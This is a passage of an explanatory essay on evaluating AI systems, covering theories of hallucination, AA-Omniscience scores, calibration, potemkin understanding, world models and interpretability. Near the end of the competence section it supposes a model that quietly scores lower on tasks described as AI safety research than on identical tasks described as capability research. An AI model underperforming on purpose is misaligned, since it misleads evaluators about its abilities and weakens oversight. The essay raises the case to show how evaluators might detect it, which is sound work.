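The article's explanation starts with a comparison between writing an answer and judging one. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by asking whether it gives a proposed answer more than a certain probability. Imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model fresh from pre-training and with some small terms left out,

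$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in judging}$$

Because spelling follows patterns, a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and will rarely misspell. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is the right one. An error rate of one half in judging dates implies an error rate close to 100% in writing them.

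Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen once to estimate how much is missing. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. If the model answers those questions, it will nearly always be wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Country capitals appear in the text many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

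The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures one way the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. If *δ* is zero and *s* is 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

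The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaning the data wouldn't avoid the problem. But it doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI explicitly rejects that claim. A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the bound allows this because the model's *δ* is large. Training after the first stage can move a model in that direction.

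### Rival explanations and objections

Rare facts can't be the whole explanation. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other articles' references. Kalai and colleagues raise this case and suggest that the model may be a poor fit for the task. They illustrate poor fit with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Because it uses only the words "out of", it must be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its training data.

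False statements in the training text are another cause. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model repeating a popular misconception isn't guessing. It may give the same wrong answer every time, and a consistency check won't catch the error because both answers will agree. The wording of the question can also matter, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* treats prompting and the model itself as separate sources of error.

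The claim about incentives also lacks some evidence. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy penalises a method for reducing errors, but they do not show that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. They also do not compare a model trained to maximise accuracy with one trained under penalties for wrong answers.

Terven and colleagues tested whether training with penalties could teach a model to abstain when it should. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with a reward that made answering worthwhile only above a stated probability of being correct. None of their changes to the training produced consistent gains, so bad incentives may not be the only obstacle. But they used just 504 questions, and a larger effort might succeed.

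Training a separate component to decide which of the model's answers to release worked better than changing the model itself. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than a system that always abstains. Better scoring gives developers a reason to build systems that abstain well, but they still have to work out how to build them.

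Another objection is that a guess can be useful. A doctor with a puzzling patient may want a list of unlikely diagnoses to rule out, and a system that doesn't answer below 75% confidence would withhold them. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for answers like "I would guess". They also accept that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

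### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's page on the current version, it removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026. The page defines the hallucination rate as

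$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%.

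| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below 79% | 4% | about 4 at most |

The share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly is its hallucination rate times the share it doesn't answer correctly, which includes refusals. Argon therefore can't have answered more than about 4% of questions incorrectly, even if it answered none correctly.

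Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With one point off per error, Fable has the highest net score. With nine points off, Fable would score about −29, and Argon would score higher if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. Either model might abstain more if told about the penalty. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Fable even for work in which a false answer does far more harm than a missing one.

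The hallucination rate is also misleading by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, and a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to the 20 it declined, its rate rises to 100%, although it makes the same number of errors.

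Combining the measures avoids the worst of this. Raschka reports that accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking score, and the share of failures in which the system gave no wrong answer makes up another 5%. Of those 15 points, the abstaining system from the start of this section would get 6 + 5 = 11 and the guessing system only 6.4, all from accuracy, so at least one prominent ranking no longer rewards that system's guesses.

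Models have also improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. Fable scored 67 on a harder set of questions. Leaked questions probably don't explain the high scores, since the 86 models tested at the October relaunch did no better on the public questions than on the private ones.

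### Calibration

A system can say how confident it is in each answer instead of only answering or abstaining. Its confidence is calibrated if, at every level, it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The statistician Philip Dawid defined calibration this way for weather forecasts in 1982. It should rain on 80% of the days for which the forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain.

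The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. For *n* answers with stated confidence *qᵢ*, where *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose a system gives a right answer with 90% confidence, a wrong answer with 80% and another right answer with 60%. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16, and their average, the system's score, is 0.27. It would have scored 0.25 by giving 50% confidence every time, because its one confident mistake outweighed its two right answers.

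Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. A forecaster in a city where it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. Similarly, a medical system that got 95% on MedQA and claimed 95% confidence in every answer would be calibrated on that exam, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor find the 64 wrong answers.

Here are three systems that give the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

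| System | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 answers | yes | 0.240 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 15% on the other 40 (6 right) | yes | 0.105 |
| C | 100% on the same 60 answers, 50% on the other 40 | no | 0.160 |

All three have the same accuracy, and A and B are equally well calibrated, but only B and C separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. C has a better Brier score than A despite its poor calibration. As Terven and colleagues note, the score reflects both qualities, so an improvement in it doesn't prove that calibration has improved. To see why, group the answers by stated confidence. Let *wₖ* be the share of answers in group *k*, *qₖ* their stated confidence, *rₖ* the share of them that are right, and *r* the share right overall. Then

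$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (q_k - r_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (r_k - r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The first sum is the calibration error, which is 0 for A and B and 0.055 for C. The second sum rewards separating right answers from wrong ones and is 0 for A and 0.135 for B and C. The last term is 0.24 for all three because it depends only on accuracy.

Separation makes abstention useful. If each error loses three points, a system should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. A would decline everything and score 0, while B and C would each give the same 60 answers and score 54 − 3 × 6 = 36. C's poor calibration does no harm at this penalty, but it would if each error lost 19 points, which raises the threshold to 95%. B would then decline every question and score 0, while C, certain of its 60 answers, would give them all and score 54 − 19 × 6 = −60.

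A calibration measure also can't replace a count of errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. This model is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers are false, and people who ignore the reported confidence will believe them.

Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues adjusted their selector's confidence on TriviaQA, then used the selector unchanged on NQ-Open, where it released so many wrong answers that it scored no better than never answering. A hospital would therefore have to check a system's stated confidence on its own patients, even if the developer had shown that the system was calibrated on an exam.

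## Testing understanding across connected tasks

A doctor who understands diabetes can explain what it is, recognise it in a patient, predict what would happen if he skipped his insulin, and find a mistake in a colleague's notes. If understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, an AI system that understands diabetes should be able to do most of these things too. Researchers can therefore check whether its answers to different kinds of question are consistent with one another, instead of asking it more questions of one kind.

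### Why a short exam works for people

An exam can't cover everything a student might get wrong, but teachers trust exams because students misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so one is enough to reveal the mistake.

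Their formal version starts with interpretations. An interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to each piece of text that it treats as a valid definition or example of the concept and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, *f\**, and a set *Fₕ* of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a set of test items, with none to spare, such that

$$f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

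In words, any person who gets every item in *S* right has understood the concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only three ways. The table shows how someone with each interpretation would answer when asked whether a three-line poem is a haiku.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a bus | 4-6-4 poem about a pond | 5-7-5 poem about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes |
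| Mistake: 5-8-5 | no | no | no |
| Mistake: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistake: any three lines about nature | no | yes | yes |
| Machine: 5-7-5, but never about snow | yes | no | no |

The poems about the bus and the pond form a keystone set because every person with a mistaken interpretation gets at least one of them wrong, though neither poem alone would catch everyone. The machine in the last row gets both right but still rejects a good haiku about snow. No person misunderstands haiku in this way, so the examiner had no reason to include a question that would reveal the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

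Let *Fₗ* be the set of interpretations that language models might have. If *Fₗ* = *Fₕ*, a keystone set for people also works for models. A model that passes then has one of the human interpretations and agrees with *f\** on all of *S*, so its interpretation must be *f\**.

The paper's abstract goes further and says that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which doesn't follow. A human exam may catch strange misunderstandings by luck. For example, a machine that rejected all poems about vehicles would have a very odd idea of haiku, but it would still fail a question that asked whether a haiku about a bus was a haiku. Nobody can count on this without experiments to find out which misunderstandings models have.

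### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and are now well out of date.

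The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether examples fit a concept, writing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete the third line of an ABAB poem, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked separately, it recognised that these words don't rhyme.

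These are the results for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for judging examples. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random would be wrong half the time, so it would score 1 on their scale. This is the correction for guessing described earlier, with two options instead of four. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, twice its error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. If it has a slightly wrong idea of the concept, it isn't guessing, and the plain error rate is more informative. A score of 0.55 means that the models misjudged about 27.5% of the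 examples.

In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give a different overall rate for judging examples, 0.44. This can't be the average of the seven models' rates, which run from 0.47 to 0.66. The version they posted online gives 0.55, which is the average of those rates.

A model that fails to use a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked them, in a separate query, whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in only 1.5%. (The paper reports these rates doubled, too.) A model that always took haiku to be 5-8-5 would be wrong without ever contradicting itself. But the large differences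 between models suggest that incoherence was not a fixed feature of language models, even in early 2025.

In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not mark this answer correct when grading it. About 31% of the grades did not match whether the answer was meant to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 0.62 and call it a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, only the original 31% can be a lower bound on how often something went wrong, and a grading error is not necessarily a misunderstanding.

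### Do people pass this test?

One objection in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* is that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. That is a fair objection to the rates for judging examples, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which were 40% without any doubling.

Its better objection is that people, too, can define concepts they can't use. Some students who memorise definitions for exams couldn't write a Shakespearean sonnet or construct a game with a dominant strategy. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove that even a person understands the concept, and a model that fails in the same way hasn't been shown to misunderstand it in a way that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and rhyming "out" with "soft" is a convincing one.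 But they didn't give the tasks to people. To measure how people and models differ, someone would have to find people who define the concepts correctly and count how often they fail to apply them.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, requiring a model to define a concept and judge several examples correctly, then checked whether it got ten more right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, as it was for the ConceptARC puzzles, and a model that made only occasional mistakes would often miss it.

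Some of the marking is also doubtful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a page that displays items from the benchmark with the models' answers, includes a game theory task about a couple choosing what to wear on a date. The models had to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric, or the same from either side. Gemini 2.0 gave both people equal payoffs in every situation, which does make the game symmetric, but the page marks this answer wrong. GPT-4o did the same with slightly different numbers and was marked correct. One bad mark doesn't explain a 40% failure rate, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

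Other answers are easier to accept as failures. The IKEA effect is people's tendency to overvalue things they have made themselves. Models read a woman's complaint that her husband wouldn't eat a cake she had baked, and had to add a line of dialogue showing that the effect was absent. GPT-4o had her say that he didn't value the things she spent time on, which doesn't show how much she values the cake herself.

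*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) isn't a replication, but it looked for a similar gap in two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. It compared how well they could judge whether an answer was acceptable with how well they could list the acceptable answers. With reasoning turned off, both models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on simple algorithmic tasks. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. With reasoning turned on, the gaps shrank to 0.008 and 0.035. So some of what looks like a missing connection between two abilities may come from not letting the model reason before it answers. On code, however, both models had a large gap when they answered without reasoning.

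### Right turns and wrong maps

Another way to test understanding is to check whether a model's answers fit a single picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with the streets of Manhattan. They trained models on taxi routes, without giving them a map. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with a little random variation, and some on random walks.

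All the models scored very well on the usual measure. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues point out that legal moves can be poor evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but it can make an illegal move only when some column is full. Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible positions with no full column is

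$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

The program would be certain to make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, the same turns are possible from then on, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If the routes end at different corners, some continuations will be possible from only one of them, and the model should be able to identify those continuations, which they call distinction.

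| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The accuracy scores in the second column are almost identical, but the models differ greatly in the other two columns. These differences matter when a driver has to take a detour, though she might not notice them otherwise. Vafa and colleagues forced the models to make detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. When 10% of turns were replaced, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 8% of the time, compared with 99% without detours. The model trained on random walks still produced a valid route 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

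Language models showed a similar pattern on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to place everyone. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further statements after one set than after the other.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. The researchers concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the real map.

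Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by looking inside the same model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from its internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they changed the model's record of the taxi's location, its next move suited the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead. So the model had a good map and used it. Its errors came from losing track of its position on the map, mostly on long and unusual routes.

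Results from Beckmann and colleagues also cast doubt on what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, and the model had located the taxi correctly in all of them, including 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because the continuations were hard routes on which the model later got lost. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, though more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

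The models trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections. This is consistent with the models' poor scores on Vafa's tests, although failing to find something inside a model is weaker evidence than finding it. The original conclusion still seems about right for these models.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

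Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has discovered Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other things. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the difference between their achievements as the difference between predicting what happens next and capturing why it happens.

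They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. Then they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and looked at what forces it predicted elsewhere. A model that had already worked out Newton's law should need few examples. This model predicted the forces badly. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions in five samples of solar systems, and it found five different ones. The correct law is

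$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample, the program found *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)). In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance at all. Such formulas are probably best taken as a sign that the predictions followed no simple law, not as laws that the model had learned.

The test was harder than it looks because the orbit model had only positions. A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a planet's path contains very little information about its mass, and nobody can calculate the force without the mass. A simpler program recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave it the true masses, distances and velocities. But the missing masses can't fully explain the orbit model's failure, because a model that had the right law without the masses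 would at least have predicted that the force weakens with distance.

Another result from the same paper helps explain how a model can make accurate predictions with a poor picture of what it is predicting. Models trained on games of Othello usually predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board after a series of moves, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The model had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves, but a new task, such as working out which player has more pieces, may require the rest.

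### Three accounts of what a test measures

These experiments assume that certain tasks are connected, so that failing one is evidence against an ability that success on another seemed to show. The justification for this assumption depends on what it means for a test to measure an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology.

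| Account | A test of reasoning is valid if |
|---|---|
| Denny Borsboom (2004) | reasoning really exists in those tested, and differences in it cause differences in their scores |
| Samuel Messick (1989) and Michael Kane | evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from the scores |
| Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) | scores are related to other tasks and abilities in the way that a theory of reasoning predicts |

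Borsboom's account is the most demanding. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave as if it were reasoning like a human. A defender of the account could reply that researchers can look for the mechanism, but Freiesleben says they have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular city or the addition of numbers, and a mechanism for addition is very different from one for reasoning.

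Messick and Kane avoid this problem by asking only whether the evidence supports a given conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka took this approach in the work discussed earlier. Freiesleben objects here that the approach offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Without a definition, researchers can't say what evidence would support the claim that a model reasons well. He notes that Kane himself thought such abstract abilities need a network of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl describe.

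An ability in such a network is defined by its connections to tasks and other abilities. Freiesleben illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human abilities. It places narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and a general factor at the top. A researcher who wants to test reasoning would first write down which tasks it should help with and how strongly it should correlate with memory. It would then be clear that a benchmark containing only number sequences covers too little.

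Borsboom objects that few, if any, terms in psychology can be defined in this way. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have trouble building rich networks because people can't take hundreds of tests, whereas a language model can.

The harder problem is that the theory describes people. We take for granted that people who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that this connection was weak in the models they tested. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out differently from the human one. He would still start with the human network, because readers will interpret "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. That is a good reason to use the human network as a list of predictions to check, but not to assume that any of them are true of models. A single high score on a reasoning benchmark does not check any of these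 predictions.

### Separating ability from size

If scores in mathematics and law rise together across hundreds of language models, the cause could be model size rather than one underlying ability that both tests draw on. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to spell better because both shoe size and spelling ability increase with age.

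Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to correct for this. Psychologists estimate human abilities with latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Applied to language models, these ignore size, and the main "ability" they find is often little more than size under another name. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but these ignore measurement error, so they treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as if they were abilities. Kearns combines the two:

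$$\text{size} \rightarrow \text{abilities} \rightarrow \text{scores} \leftarrow \text{measurement error}$$

Kearns fitted a statistical model to a large set of public benchmark results. In it, an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, along with errors such as wrong answer keys. Allowing for complexity, this described the data better than a latent factor model and, unlike that model, did not produce a dominant factor that merely reflected size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

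Better prediction is good evidence that the estimated abilities are more than a summary of particular tests. But they are patterns across many AI models, and may not hold for the one a buyer has. Defining concepts and using them may improve together across hundreds of models, even if one of those models defines the IKEA effect correctly and misapplies it. Statistical models of this kind can suggest which tasks usually go together, but someone still has to test those tasks on the system in question.

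### When a low score hides ability

A system can also fail at something it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she actually says. A tired speaker who loses her way in a long sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. One may do worse only because the test imposes a constraint on it that the other doesn't face, so he recommended making the constraints as similar as possible.

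The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the mistake of concluding that a model lacks an ability without checking what else could have made it fail. They also warn against assuming that a model can't be truly competent if it solves a problem differently from a person. The taxi model's obstacle was internal, but obstacles can also be external. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's score at medium effort more than doubled when the software stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

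The formal definition of potemkin understanding doesn't allow for this distinction. It counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if its interpretation differs from the correct one for even one piece of text. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a line doesn't understand haiku. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to treating mental abilities as all or nothing. If they come in degrees, failure on one type of task shows that a model's ability is limited, not absent.

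*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that models often recognise names they fail to produce. Fourteen models tested in English failed to produce the name 11.6% to 39.0% of the time, and each recognised most of the names it failed to produce. For OLMo-2-13B, these recognised names outnumbered unrecognised ones by about ten to one. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a model may do so by ruling out the alternatives. But even when the paper counted all borderline cases as unrecognised, the ratio in its main results was still 7.6 to 1 in English and 3.6 to 1 in Chinese. A test of recall alone would have missed this knowledge.

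People can excuse any failure by appealing to hidden competence, so the appeal needs to be tested, just as a suspected shortcut does. Someone who thinks that an obstacle is hiding an ability should name the obstacle, predict that the score will rise without it, and then remove it. Beckmann and colleagues did this when they reinforced the taxi's position. Even if the score rises, the ability is of little use to a hospital that has to run the system with the obstacle in place.

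How far a system falls short of its ability may also depend on what the task is for. Suppose a model completes 60% of a large set of programming tasks when the instructions describe them as research on making AI more capable, but only 40% when the same tasks are described as research on making AI safer.

Because the tasks are the same, a lack of programming skill can't explain the difference. If the model gives no sign that it is holding back, an evaluator who sees only the safety version will probably take 40% as the limit of what it can do. Describing the same task in several ways can expose such a gap, but only if the model does its best under at least one of the descriptions.

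## Examining how the system produces its answers

An accuracy score describes answers that a system has already given. A doctor using the system for a new patient needs to know whether an answer that nobody has checked is right. The same process produces the new answer, so if researchers can learn how it works, they may be able to predict which new cases it will handle well.

Queloz and Beckmann build their account of AI understanding on this point, because a model could score 95% either by connecting symptoms with diseases or by picking up cues in the wording. They argue against the deflationists that a doctor who asks for the right kind of pattern matching is in effect asking about understanding. A deflationist could accept the distinction between good and bad pattern matching and still refuse to call the good kind "understanding", perhaps because she thinks understanding also requires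 consciousness. She would then agree with Queloz and Beckmann about what the doctor should look for.

### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. For each piece of text it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. A feature is a pattern in the numbers that stands for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If we picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space. Features can raise or lower one another's activity, which is how a model links Michael Jordan to basketball. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a procedure, such as addition.

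Researchers study these structures in two main ways. They train probes, which are small programs that read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not whether the information affects the answer. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing the answer. They can suppress or strengthen a feature, or copy activations from one question into another. When researchers strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one model, its answers kept returning to the bridge.

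### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked it which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

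The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question didn't name. The model might have inferred preeclampsia and then recalled its other symptoms, or it might have learned that the words in the question often appear near "visual disturbances". The researchers investigated in four steps:

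1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using 30 million features, many of which stand for something a person can recognise.
2. They calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another on this question, and dropped the weak influences. The result is called an attribution graph.
3. They grouped features with related meanings, such as the various features for preeclampsia.
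4. They suppressed some of these groups in the original model to check whether the graph was right about it.

In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated the preeclampsia features, which activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

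The new question is the most persuasive part of the result. Suppressing features can disrupt a model in many ways, so a nonsensical answer would have been hard to interpret. But we would expect a switch to the second most plausible disease if the model used the diagnosis as a step toward its answer.

Another experiment from the same study tested a more exact prediction. The model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

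These interventions show that the model's question depended on its internal diagnosis. Tracking truth also requires the diagnosis to depend on the patient. To test that, researchers would have to change the case notes, for example by making the patient a man, and see whether the preeclampsia features stopped activating.

Queloz and Beckmann say that evidence like this can justify local trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. The connections concern preeclampsia, so they don't justify trusting the model about thyroid disease. Even local trust needs more than one textbook case. Lindsey and colleagues also warn against relying on such tools to trust medical answers without a human expert. In another of their examples, a woman had a sudden, severe headache that suggested bleeding around the brain. The model's features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis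 was not a particularly likely diagnosis. They report that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. So we can't infer from the examples how often the model reasons through a diagnosis. The imitation network also doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses.

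### Adding on a circle

Researchers know much more about how small networks do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because counting starts again after 12. In an early experiment, a network learned its training sums but failed on new ones, so it had apparently just memorised the answers. After further training, it could do the new sums as well. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

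Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network had learned to add numbers when counting restarts at 0 after 112. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A sum that goes past the top of the circle continues around from 0.

It then has to turn the final angle back into a number. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

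$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where each *k* is a different circle, on which moving up by one number turns the angle by *k*/113 of a full turn. The right answer gets the highest possible score, because the angle in the brackets is then zero or a whole number of turns.
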